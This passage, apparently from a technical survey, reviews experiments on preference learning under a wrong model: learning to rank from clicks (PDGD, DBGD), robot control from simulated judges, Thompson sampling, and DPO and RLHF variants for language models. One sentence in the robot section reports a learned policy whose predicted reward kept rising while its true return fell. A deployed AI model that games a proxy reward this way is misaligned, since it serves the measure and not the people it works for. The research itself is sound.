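A learner that compares close neighbors may still come near the option with the highest average utility. Suppose 60% of readers want an answer of 100 words and 40% want 400, and each person's utility falls with the square of the distance from their ideal. Average utility then peaks at 220 words. If readers always vote for the length closer to their ideal, 60% vote for the shorter of any two lengths in this range, and Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent moves toward 100 words. If each reader's choices are instead noisy and follow a smooth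 link, small differences in utility shift the vote proportionally. Readers who care more about a change are then more likely to vote for the length they prefer, so the average vote follows the slope of average utility. With small enough comparison steps, the same algorithm settles near 220 words.

Some researchers avoid the question of utility by looking for the policy that does best in comparisons against any other. This goal makes sense even when preferences are cyclic. Zhang and Ying object that when a true reward exists, the policy that wins most comparisons may not earn the most reward. In their gamble, if the judge always picks the higher reward and q is below 3/8, the policy that always earns 1 wins.

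## Simulations with ranked search results, robots and bandits

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses how the feedback is generated, and so can deliberately violate one of the learner's assumptions and measure how much its performance drops. Researchers have often done this with search rankings, where the learner receives only clicks and must infer which results the user looked at.

### Learning a ranking from clicks

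Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2018), in *Differentiable Unbiased Online Learning to Rank*, proposed Pairwise Differentiable Gradient Descent (PDGD) as an alternative to Yue and Joachims' Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent (DBGD), which compares slightly different rankers and moves towards the winners. PDGD computes a score for each document from its features. Each search then has four steps:

1. Fill the results page from the top. At each place, a remaining document's chance of selection is proportional to the exponential of its score.
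2. Show the page and record the clicks.
3. Assume that the user saw every result above a clicked one, and also the first unclicked result below it. Infer that the user prefers each clicked result to each unclicked one they saw.
4. For each inferred preference, take a gradient step that makes the preferred document more likely to come before the other, multiplied by a weight.

If the user clicks only the third of five results, the learner infers that the third is better than the first, second and fourth, but infers nothing about the fifth.

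The weight corrects for users' tendency to click results near the top. Let R be the list the user saw and R* the same list with the two documents swapped. The weight is P(R*)/(P(R) + P(R*)), where P is the learner's probability of showing each list.

Suppose a and b are equally good, and the learner puts a on top 90% of the time. Users click only the top result in 40% of searches and only the lower one in 10%. Without weights, the learner would infer that a is better in 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 37% of searches and that b is better in 13%, so a's lead would grow even though b is just as good. With weights, a preference inferred when a is on top counts for 0.1, and one inferred when b is on top counts for 0.9. The total for a is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, and the total for b is the same.

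Oosterhuis and de Rijke proved that, under their assumptions about clicks, PDGD's average update is a sum over pairs of documents, where each pair's term pushes the ranker towards preferring the better document. The softmax policy gradient has the same form, and Mei and colleagues showed that a learner using it can still settle on the wrong action when actions share features. The proof for PDGD likewise does not guarantee that it finds the best ranking.

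### Users who skip results

The first tests of PDGD used simulated users who read from the top down, so PDGD's assumption about what they saw was always true. In *Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting*, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2019) tested what happens when it is false. They used three large datasets from commercial search engines, in which human judges had graded each document's relevance to a query from 0 to 4. They did 125 runs for each type of user, each with a million searches and ten results per page.

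The perfect user looks at everything, never clicks an irrelevant document and always clicks a perfectly relevant one. The almost random user clicks 40% of the irrelevant documents they see and 60% of the perfectly relevant ones. One version of this user reads from the top and has a 50% chance of stopping after each click, which fits PDGD's assumption. The other looks at the result in position r with probability 1/r, whatever they did with the other results, so they may click the fifth result without seeing the fourth.

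The table gives NDCG@10, which scores the top ten results for new queries from 0 to 1, with more weight on relevant documents near the top.

| Simulated user | Yahoo: PDGD | Yahoo: DBGD | MSLR: PDGD | MSLR: DBGD | Istella: PDGD | Istella: DBGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.442 | 0.426 | 0.592 | 0.554 |
| Almost random, reads from the top | 0.730 | 0.696 | 0.420 | 0.320 | 0.563 | 0.415 |
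| Almost random, skips results | 0.729 | 0.692 | 0.424 | 0.320 | 0.570 | 0.422 |

Violating the assumption barely changed PDGD's performance. On MSLR, a Microsoft dataset, PDGD scored 0.420 when the assumption was true and 0.424 when it was false, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs.

The likely reason is that the proof needs a weaker condition than the one assumed. As Oosterhuis and de Rijke point out, when two lists differ only in that a better and a worse document are swapped, the proof requires only that the learner is more likely to infer the right preference from one list than the wrong preference from the other. Suppose the worse document is first and the better one third, and users who see them click 40% and 60% of the time. A user who skips results sees the third position a third of the time, so the learner infers the right preference with probability (0.6/3)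 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12. After the swap, it infers the wrong one with probability (0.4/3) × (1 − 0.6), or about 0.05. The same argument works for any two positions, so the proof still holds for this user, whose behavior violates the assumption.

DBGD did much worse when users clicked almost at random, falling from 0.426 to 0.320 on MSLR. This drop comes from noisy and position-dependent clicks, since it is the same whether or not users skip results. PDGD lost only about 0.02. Both methods use gradients, so that cannot explain the difference.

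Part of the difference comes from how DBGD searches. Oosterhuis and de Rijke also ran a version of DBGD that always knew which of its two rankers scored higher on the current query. It reached 0.438 on MSLR, still slightly below PDGD's 0.442 with perfect clicks. But the experiment used one fixed step size per method for all users, and DBGD might have handled noise better with smaller steps.

DBGD has a regret bound and PDGD does not, but Oosterhuis and de Rijke argue that the bound does not apply to linear rankers, which nearly all earlier work used. A linear ranker sorts documents by a weighted sum of their features, so multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the ranking. This means there is no single best set of weights, although the bound assumes there is one.

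The bound also assumes that a small change in the weights changes utility only slightly. Suppose the weights (1, 0) give a utility of 0.8 and (0, 1) give 0.6. Then (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) also give 0.8 and 0.6, although they are only about 0.0014 apart. As the weights shrink further, the slope between them grows without limit. Measuring only the direction of the weights would avoid this problem, but the published bound does not cover that case. The authors also had no theoretical explanation for PDGD's better results.

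### Methods that model clicks

Counterfactual methods learn from a log of past searches and rely on a model of attention, which gives the probability that users look at each position. The methods divide each click by this probability, known as the propensity. If users look at the fifth result in one search out of five, a click there counts as five. This removes the position effect on average, provided that the propensities are correct and users have some chance of seeing every document.

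*To Model or to Intervene* (Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) compared two such methods with PDGD across a million searches on the Yahoo data. The ten types of simulated user differed in how randomly they clicked, how quickly they lost attention further down the page and whether they ever looked past the tenth result. All three methods used gradient steps. The researchers gave the counterfactual methods the true propensities and tuned them, but not PDGD, separately for each type of user.

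The better counterfactual method beat PDGD when there was little noise, moderate position bias and no cutoff at the tenth result. When clicks were nearly random and there was no cutoff, both counterfactual methods performed worse than the simple ranker that produced the log, while PDGD did much better. PDGD also beat the counterfactual methods whenever attention fell as 1/r² with rank r, even for users who met every assumption of those methods.

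Jagerman and colleagues attribute that last result to variance. When attention falls as 1/r², a click in tenth place gets a hundred times the weight of one at the top, so a few accidental clicks can outweigh much good evidence. These failures happened with a correct model of attention, so they are not evidence about misspecification. The cutoff at the tenth result is different, because no weight can correct for a document that users never see. PDGD beat both counterfactual methods for every type of user with a cutoff.

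Because PDGD explores, its users at first saw worse results than the original ranker would have given them. PDGD took about 1,000 searches to overtake that ranker with perfect users and 21,000 with nearly random ones. A counterfactual method doesn't show users untested rankings while it learns.

*Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Ai, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when a model of attention is wrong. The researchers measured propensities by showing randomly ordered results to simulated users, who looked at the first position about 11 times as often as the tenth. They then changed the users so that this ratio ranged from about 1.6 to about 130, while a counterfactual method kept its old weights. That method performed badly when the new users were very different from the old ones. PDGD stayed stable and did slightly better than the other methods at both extremes.

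This supports the weak form of the claim, but the use of gradients is again not the cause of the stability. Two other counterfactual methods, which estimate the propensities from the same clicks they learn from, were also relatively stable. The method that failed used a fixed propensity estimate.

PDGD also has a weakness, because its weights assume that it drew each list from its own scores. Ai and colleagues violated this assumption in two ways. The table gives the resulting NDCG@10 for a neural network on the Yahoo data.

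| How the lists were chosen | PDGD | Counterfactual method with measured propensities | Taking clicks at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, using the learner's scores | 0.756 | 0.753 | 0.740 |
| Always in order of the learner's scores | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.734 |
| By another ranker, from a log | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.738 |

On logged data from a version of the Istella dataset, PDGD scored 0.028, while the counterfactual method scored 0.714. PDGD avoids modeling attention by controlling what users see, and it can fail outright without that control. This sudden failure of a gradient method counts against the strong form of the claim. *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, also from 2020, tries to combine both approaches with a click-modeling method that accounts for changes to the ranking during data collection. It reports good results both online and from logs.

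A learner can also do well online by fitting a preference model. *PairRank* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) fits a logistic model of which document in a pair is better, computes how certain each prediction is, and shuffles only documents whose order is uncertain. Over 5,000 searches on two datasets, it beat PDGD and DBGD with every type of user. A simpler learner that fitted the same kind of model by stochastic gradient descent, with no deliberate exploration, did about as well as PDGD.

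The simulated clicks depended on human relevance grades, not on a logistic function of the documents' features, so PairRank's model was almost certainly wrong. PairRank still performed best, which is evidence that a wrong preference model doesn't necessarily do much harm. But the comparison wasn't entirely even, because Jia and colleagues tuned PairRank on validation data and took the settings for PDGD and DBGD from the original papers. The simulated users also read from the top down, as both PairRank and PDGD assume.

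### Robots and the wrong link function

Zhang and Ying tested the effect of a wrong link function on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. After each pair of 1,000-step runs, 101 simulated judges voted on which run was better. Their votes followed either a logistic or a linear link. Every method started with a policy that imitated an expert and updated it 1,000 times. The researchers repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds.

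Sign-SZPO follows the majority vote, while ZPG converts the share of votes into a difference in reward by assuming a logistic link function. Online DPO (direct preference optimization) fits the policy directly to the votes, using a formula that relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Reward modeling fits a Bradley–Terry model of reward and then trains the policy on that model's predictions. The evolution strategy keeps whichever policy the judges prefer and needs no link function. The table gives the average return of the final policy, with confidence intervals.

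| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic judges | HalfCheetah, linear judges | Hopper, logistic judges | Hopper, linear judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1588.9 ± 95.9 | 1541.7 ± 107.4 | 3054.7 ± 90.0 | 3006.1 ± 93.8 |
| ZPG | 1733.5 ± 72.9 | 1345.6 ± 44.1 | 3078.8 ± 86.1 | 2830.8 ± 100.6 |
| Online DPO | 536.8 ± 45.4 | 305.1 ± 51.3 | 1249.8 ± 45.5 | 1213.3 ± 35.2 |
| Reward modeling | 8.7 ± 78.4 | −37.0 ± 57.0 | 194.7 ± 27.0 | 195.0 ± 26.1 |
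| Evolution strategy | 168.8 ± 36.1 | 224.2 ± 40.4 | 1857.7 ± 131.3 | 1443.2 ± 115.3 |

When the judges switched to the linear link, ZPG lost 22% of its return on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper. Sign-SZPO lost about 3% and 2%, well within the intervals. When the judges used the logistic link that ZPG assumes, ZPG had a higher return than Sign-SZPO on HalfCheetah, though the intervals overlap slightly. Ignoring the link, as Sign-SZPO does, therefore seems to have reduced return only slightly when the logistic link was correct and to have helped when it was not.

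Online DPO lost 43% on HalfCheetah but only 3% on Hopper, so the effect of the same change of link can vary greatly between tasks. Reward modeling did so badly with the correct link that its other results are little help in judging the wrong one. Zhang and Ying found that its policy kept earning more predicted reward while its true return fell below that of the starting policy. Reward modeling also needed half of its runs to fit the reward model.

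The evolution strategy is a useful check because it assumes no link. Its return still fell by 22% on Hopper and rose by a third on HalfCheetah, so something other than misspecification must have caused those changes. One possible cause is the reliability of the votes. With Zhang and Ying's settings for HalfCheetah, a run that is better by 100 wins 57% of votes from logistic judges and 55% from linear ones, so a majority of the 101 judges is right about 93% and 84% of the time, respectively. For very large differences, however, the linear judges are more reliable.

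Some of ZPG's loss may therefore come from the difference in noise rather than the wrong link. A version of ZPG that inverts the linear link, tested with the linear judges, would separate the two effects, but the comparison does not include one. Sign-SZPO's stable results make it less likely that noise explains all of the loss.

In a smaller test, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid, where its moves did not always take it where it intended. The learners collected 1,000 runs between updates. With the wrong link, ZPG reached about the same final return as Sign-SZPO but took longer. This fits Zhang and Ying's argument that a wrong link mainly distorts the size of ZPG's steps. Online DPO ended with a worse policy than Sign-SZPO.

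### Thompson sampling with the wrong noise

*Thompson Sampling with the Online Bootstrap* (Eckles and Kaptein, 2014) replaces the posterior in Thompson sampling with many copies of a simple estimate. Each new reward updates each copy with probability one half, so the copies differ. To choose an arm, the learner picks copies at random and takes the arm with the highest estimate.

The spread of the copies reflects the actual noise in the rewards. Suppose the learner has pulled an arm 100 times and the arm's rewards have a standard deviation of 2. The copies' averages will typically differ from the overall average by about 2/√100 = 0.2. Ordinary Thompson sampling with an assumed standard deviation of 1 would put the uncertainty at 0.1 and explore too little.

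Eckles and Kaptein tested this by comparing ordinary and bootstrap Thompson sampling on eight arms whose rewards varied by different amounts. Both used a linear model that could represent every arm's mean exactly, but the ordinary version assumed the same noise for all arms. The best arm had a mean of 1.40 and the next best 1.36. Over 10,000 rounds and 100 simulations, the bootstrap version earned more, and its lead grew as the noise became more uneven. With fairly mild unevenness, the difference was statistically significant after 1,000 rounds.

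Bootstrap and ordinary Thompson sampling performed similarly over a million rounds when rewards were 0 or 1 and the ordinary version had the right model. But the bootstrap version needs enough copies. With only ten, the best arm may look worse than another arm in every copy, and the learner then never tries it. The researchers used 1,000 copies in the test with uneven noise.

These results agree with Fan and Glynn's proofs that underestimating noise makes a learner stop choosing good arms too early. They do not cover a wrong model of the means, which caused the monopolist's failure.

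None of these simulations compares a policy gradient learner with Thompson sampling using the same wrong model and equally careful tuning. Such a test would have to give both learners the same features, because otherwise a learner with a separate score for each arm would have an advantage unrelated to gradients. It would also have to choose the step size and the prior without using the test problems. As in the two-price example, the step size alone can greatly change a policy gradient learner's loss, so careless tuning could make either learner win.

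### Simulated users and real ones

All the simulated search users, even the almost random ones, click more often on more relevant documents, so PDGD's basic condition holds in each of these tests. Real users may prefer to click a sensational title over a useful one, as with the news site's headlines. PDGD would then learn to put the sensational result first, and more clicks would only increase its confidence in that ranking.

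Ai and colleagues also tried several methods on three million real search sessions from a commercial search engine, with human relevance judgments for 100 test queries. The learner that took clicks at face value had done clearly worse than the best methods in the simulations with logged data. On the real log it scored 0.467, close to the best method's 0.471 and slightly above PDGD's 0.464. They suggest that the engine's own ranking was already good, so a learner that mostly reproduced it would do well. The test also didn't give PDGD the setting it needs, because they couldn't change the rankings that the engine's users saw.

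The simulated judges in the robot experiments are also simpler than people. They compare whole runs by exact total reward, and they all use the same link function. A person watching two robots might care about how smoothly they move, or remember only the end of each run.

An experimenter can choose how wrong a model is, but not how often errors of that size occur in practice. After simulating both perfect and almost random users, Oosterhuis and de Rijke thought further simulations were unlikely to give more reliable conclusions and recommended experiments with real users.

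## Experiments on language models trained from preferences

Gradient steps alone do not make a learner robust to a wrong model. The main methods for training language models from preferences all use gradient steps, yet they fail under different errors, depending on what each method fits and what it assumes.

A language model is a policy that chooses a response to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People, or another model used in their place, compare two responses to the same prompt. There are too many possible responses to give each its own score, so every method has to share parameters across responses.

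### Two stages or one

The two-stage method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins by fitting a reward model r to the comparisons by maximizing the Bradley–Terry likelihood. It then uses policy gradient, typically a version called PPO that limits the size of each update, to maximize

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here y is a response drawn from the policy π, and π_ref is a reference policy, usually the language model before preference training. A larger β penalizes moving away from the reference more heavily. The second stage is a policy gradient learner trained on rewards predicted by the first-stage model, so errors in that model can lead it to a poor policy.

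Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Its loss follows from the two-stage objective in a few steps:

1. If the policy can take any form, the best one is π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
3. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, only the difference between two rewards matters, so Z cancels.
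4. Replacing π* with the policy being trained gives a loss for each pair with winner w and loser l:

−log σ(β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l))),

where σ is the logistic curve.

The quantity β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the policy's implicit reward. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, their implicit rewards differ by 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, which gives the winner a predicted win rate of 53.5%. DPO therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are limited to those that some policy in the class can produce. Step 1 assumes that the class contains the best policy, and step 3 assumes a logistic link and a single reward.

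Both methods usually learn from a fixed dataset of comparisons. The two-stage method generates new responses while it trains the policy, but only the reward model scores them. Online versions also collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses.

### When the policy class is too small

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies DPO when no policy in the class has the true reward as its implicit reward. With unlimited data, DPO then performs the projection that Pukdee and colleagues found for Bradley–Terry scores, weighting each pair by how often it is compared. Here, though, the policy class restricts the scores, so these frequencies can affect the result even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

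Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, so all three are equally likely and the expected reward is 1. The implicit rewards are (βθ, −βθ, 0), up to a constant, so raising A above C pushes B below C.

If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO matches their true difference of 1 by setting βθ to 1. This makes the best response the least likely. The table gives the results for β = 1.

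| Most comparisons are between | Probability of A, B, C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.85 |
| A and B | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 1.20 |
| B and C | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | 1.75 |
| All pairs equally | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |

In the first row, training on unlimited, accurately modeled preferences makes the policy worse. Gopalan and colleagues assume that DPO minimizes its loss exactly, so gradient steps don't cause the failure, and any other optimizer would reach the same policy.

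The two-stage method would do better here if its reward model had a separate score for each response. A small share of comparisons for each pair would then be enough, given unlimited data, to learn the correct rewards. With those rewards, the best θ is about −1, and the expected reward is 1.42. (The 1.75 in the table is higher, but that policy moves so far from the reference that it scores lower after the penalty.)

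Gopalan and colleagues' correction, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the data. The offsets may only change the reward in ways that would not alter the two-stage method's policy. When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference, and this condition is

Σ π_ref(a)·δ(a)·∇log π_ref(a) = 0,

where δ(a) is the offset for response a. In the example, the condition requires A and B to have equal offsets. Implicit rewards of (−0.5, 0.5, 0) plus offsets of (1.5, 1.5, 0) give exactly the true rewards (1, 2, 0). The fit is now perfect however often each pair appears, and θ has the right sign. For large models, AuxDPO enforces the condition only approximately, one batch of data at a time.

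AuxDPO was tested on fixed datasets with three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One test used MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. The models learned either from UltraFeedback, a general dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, or from 80% of MMLU-Pro, with correct answers marked as preferred. The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, with no model acting as judge. IPO and DPOP are variants of DPO.

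| Training data | Before training | DPO | AuxDPO | IPO | DPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4 | 27.1 | 39.3 | 31.7 | 32.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 47.2 | 48.3 |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO made the model worse at some subjects. Its accuracy in law fell from 27.3% to 23.6%, whereas AuxDPO raised it to 34.5%. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model gives good responses higher probability than bad ones, DPO lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 0.6B by 8% and AuxDPO raised it by 18%. However, IPO did better than AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro with Llama 3.2 1B trained on UltraFeedback.

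AuxDPO also clearly beat DPO when the researchers trained only the last block of a model or a small set of added weights. Both restrictions shrink the policy class, so the result supports their explanation. But the offsets might also help by absorbing mislabeled pairs, and the benchmarks can't separate the two effects. The comparison included no two-stage learner, so it doesn't show how close AuxDPO comes to its target policy.

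### When the reward class is too small

The two-stage method has the opposite weakness. Suppose the policy can now give A, B and C any probabilities, but the reward model can only produce rewards of the form (α, −α, 0). If most comparisons are between A and C, fitting the reward model gives α = 1, and the second stage optimizes a reward that ranks B, the best response, last. The table gives the expected reward for each combination, again with β = 1.

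| Reward model | Policy | Two-stage method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Unrestricted | Restricted | 1.42 | 0.85 |
| Restricted | Unrestricted | 0.85 | 1.58 |
| Restricted | Restricted | 0.85 | 0.85 |

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that this pattern is general, assuming unlimited data and exact optimization. It measures performance as reward minus the penalty. The two-stage method does at least as well as DPO if only the policy class is too small, and DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method if only the reward class is too small. If both classes are too small, the methods perform equally well when the classes allow the same rewards, and either method can do better when they don't.

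Online DPO can outperform both methods when the two perform equally well. In the bottom row of the table, a learner that kept drawing pairs from its current policy and getting them labeled would settle at an expected reward of about 1.36. It would compare B with the others more often as B became more likely. But online data doesn't always help. Shi and colleagues construct a problem with a restricted policy class in which online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed for it.

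They think the policy class is too small more often than the reward model class is. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while a policy has to choose the first token according to how well all the possible continuations would turn out. That would explain why developers can pair a large policy with a much smaller reward model. One early system used 175 billion parameters for the policy and 6 billion for the reward model.

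The same difference can affect how much data each method needs. In a task with two-token responses, where the reward depends on only k of d features, Shi and colleagues prove that DPO's squared error is of order d/n after n comparisons, while a reward model can achieve k·log(d)/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. However, achieving this rate requires searching over subsets of features, which is usually impractical. For a practical estimator, they prove only a rate of √(k·log(d)/n), which is worse than d/n at the sample sizes where their lower bound for DPO applies.

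Their main experiments were online and used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 10,000 prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Another model, trained to score harmlessness, defined the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Over three runs of each, the two-stage method did better when only the policy was restricted, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was restricted or when both were.

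The second stage in these experiments used a regression loss instead of PPO. This change probably matters little, because when the responses come from the current policy, that loss has the same average gradient as the penalized reward, up to a constant factor. A greater limitation is that the scoring model supplied both the training signal and the final grade. The experiments therefore test the theory about restricted classes but don't show whether people would prefer the responses.

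### A dispute about the reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and the two-stage method are equivalent only if the reference policy is good enough. For every pair in the data, they require

log(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)) > −(r(w) − r(l))/β.

Suppose the winner's reward is higher by 0.5 and β is 0.1. The right-hand side is −5, so the reference policy can favor the loser by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148, before the best policy for the penalized reward favors the loser too. If the reference policy's factor is 1,000, the best policy favors the loser by a factor of about 7. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO's derivation breaks down, because it assumes that the best policy agrees with people's preferences.

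This conflicts with Shi and colleagues' proof that the two methods reach the same policy whenever both classes are large enough. They seem to be right about the derivation. The formula in step 1 holds for any reference policy that gives every response some probability, and steps 2 to 4 don't require π* to favor the winner. With enough comparisons labeled at the Bradley–Terry rates, DPO would also end up favoring the loser by a factor of 7. The condition is still useful for identifying when the target that both methods share goes against human preferences.

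Yang and colleagues' concern is more realistic when each pair appears only once. The data then contain one winner instead of a winning rate of 62%, so DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap in implicit reward without limit. In the two-stage method, widening the gap without limit does not improve the objective once the reward model is fixed. Yang and colleagues also warn that DPO's gradient weakens as the policy improves, which could stall training before the winner becomes the more likely response. In this example, though, the weight on the gradient falls only from 0.50 to 0.33 by the time the two responses are equally likely. It would fall to about 0.001 if β were 1.

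Their remedy, constrained preference optimization, adds a constraint that pushes the policy to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one, not just to favor it more than the reference policy does. They report that it beats existing methods on standard benchmarks.

### Doubly robust preference optimization

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces DRPO, a method that can tolerate a wrong preference model or a wrong reference policy, as long as the other is right. The reference policy is wrong if it differs from the policy that generated the responses in the data. DRPO maximizes the probability that the new policy's response is preferred to one from the reference policy, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference.

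To estimate that probability, DRPO starts with the preference model's prediction and adds a correction. The correction is the average of the prediction's errors on the recorded comparisons, with each error weighted by how much more likely the new policy is than the reference policy to give those responses. If the preference model is right, the errors average out to zero, whatever the weights. If the reference policy is right, the weights are accurate and the correction cancels the preference model's error.

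For example, suppose the reference gives responses A and B equally often, A beats B 80% of the time, and the new policy always gives A. The new policy's true chance of beating the reference is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. A preference model that predicts 50% for every pair gives an estimate of 0.50, and the correction adds the missing 0.15. If the learner wrongly used 0.25 as the reference's probability of giving A, the weights would double and the estimate would be 0.80.

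When the preference model and the weights are both slightly wrong, the error in the corrected estimate is the product of their errors. For example, a preference model that predicts 70% instead of 80% puts the overall estimate off by 0.05. If the weights are also 25% too large, the error after the correction is only 0.0125.

The table shows which errors each method tolerates according to Xu and colleagues.

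| Method | Wrong preference model | Wrong reward model | Wrong reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage method with PPO | No | No | Yes |
| DPO | No | Yes, because it fits none | No |
| IPO | Yes | Has none | No |
| DRPO | If the reference policy is right | If the reference policy is right | If the preference model is right |

The "yes" for DPO is qualified because Xu and colleagues' comparison of DRPO with DPO and PPO assumes that the policy class contains the best policy. This assumption rules out the failure that Gopalan and colleagues describe. DRPO also needs the reference policy to give a reasonable probability to every response the new policy might choose. Otherwise the weights become huge. In practice the researchers cap them, which reintroduces some error.

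Xu and colleagues first tested the winning probability estimated by DRPO, which learns from a fixed dataset. They used movie reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences and the true probability was 0.681. They misspecified the preference model by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the reference policy by using a model from before fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the error fell steadily with more data if either part was right. If both were wrong, it barely improved after 800 comparisons. This is strong evidence for the estimate, because the researchers knew the true value and controlled both errors.

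The tests of trained policies are harder to interpret. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize, the reference policy was probably wrong because it had learned from only part of the data. With GPT-4o as the judge, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry model beat PPO, DPO and seven DPO variants. Its win rates against the variants ran from 57.5% against ORPO to 98.5% against IPO. IPO does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, so dropping that assumption was not enough to do well.

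On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, where the Bradley–Terry model is more doubtful, DRPO with that model beat PPO in 57% of comparisons and roughly tied with DPO. A version of DRPO with a more general preference model did best. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges responses to general instructions, DRPO did about as well as DPO variants designed for mislabeled data. Nobody knows the true preference model or reference policy for these datasets, so the win rates can't show which error DRPO corrected. The win rates also depend on how the judging model rates responses.

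### ComPO

DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, but it can lower both. For instance, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. *ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to pairs whose responses have similar probabilities under the reference policy. For those pairs, it proposes a method that does not maximize a preference likelihood.

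ComPO tries many small random changes to the model's parameters and checks whether each one makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. It adds up the changes that pass, subtracts those that fail, and takes a step in the resulting direction if enough of them passed. The method resembles Zhang and Ying's Sign-SZPO, which uses a judge to compare the behavior of two policies. ComPO only checks probabilities on a recorded pair, so it learns from a fixed dataset and gets no new information about what people prefer.

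Chen and colleagues prove that a basic version converges, but the proof requires a function that falls exactly when the winner becomes more likely and the loser less likely. No such function can exist if the two probabilities can move independently. Suppose the probabilities of the winner and loser go from (0.20, 0.10) to (0.22, 0.11) and then to (0.21, 0.09). Both probabilities rise in the first step and fall in the second, so the function cannot fall in either step or its reverse, which means it must stay the same throughout. But between the starting point and the end, the winner has become more likely and the loser less likely, so the function must also have fallen.

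The practical version changes only the output layer, using 1,600 or 1,800 random perturbations per pair. Chen and colleagues ran DPO on the clearer UltraFeedback pairs and then ComPO on 100 of the others. The table compares the result, averaged over five runs, with DPO on all the pairs. Both benchmarks use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures include a correction for its bias toward long answers.

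| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate: DPO | With ComPO | Arena-Hard win rate: DPO | With ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 9.7% | 11.0% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 24.1% | 25.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 4.1% | 4.7% | 12.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% | 22.8% |

ComPO's gains on AlpacaEval 2 are 0.5 to 1.6 points, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.4 to 1.0. On Arena-Hard, which doesn't correct for length, Mistral 7B Instruct lost more than 4 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the judge penalized shorter answers, since the average length fell from 513 to 468. If so, whether ComPO helped depends on the judging model and scoring rule. The experiments don't vary how the preferences arise, so they provide little evidence on whether avoiding a preference likelihood protects a learner from misspecifying it.

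## Observations of deployed systems

No published deployment appears to have compared a gradient learner with a posterior learner under a known model error. In the cases below, Thompson sampling is used in website tests and health apps, and online policy gradient in products built on language models, so the two kinds of learner are never used on the same task. Each case can show how one learner performed, but not whether the other kind would have done better.

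### Website tests

Companies often use Thompson sampling to choose between versions of a web page. In *Effects of Model Misspecification on Bayesian Bandits*, Sweeney, van Adelsberg and colleagues (2020) examined problems with the usual reward models. They used data simulated to match real industry tests, so their results are not direct observations of a deployed system.

The standard models assume that each version has a fixed response rate, so any variation in the rates counts as evidence about the versions. In the first case, two versions had average rates of 20% and 21% and up to 500 visitors a day each, but the daily rates varied because the mix of visitors changed. In both runs that Sweeney and colleagues describe, a rule that ends the test once a version has a 95% probability of being best would have picked the worse version on the first day. This mistake becomes more likely as the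 rates vary more. Its probability on the first day would be about 2% if the rates were fixed, and about 15% if each version's daily rate had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

Comparing the model with the data revealed the error. A well-calibrated model's 80% intervals should contain about 80% of the daily rates, but the logistic model's intervals contained far fewer for the version it favored. The intervals for the other version looked fine only because the learner had shown that version to so few people.

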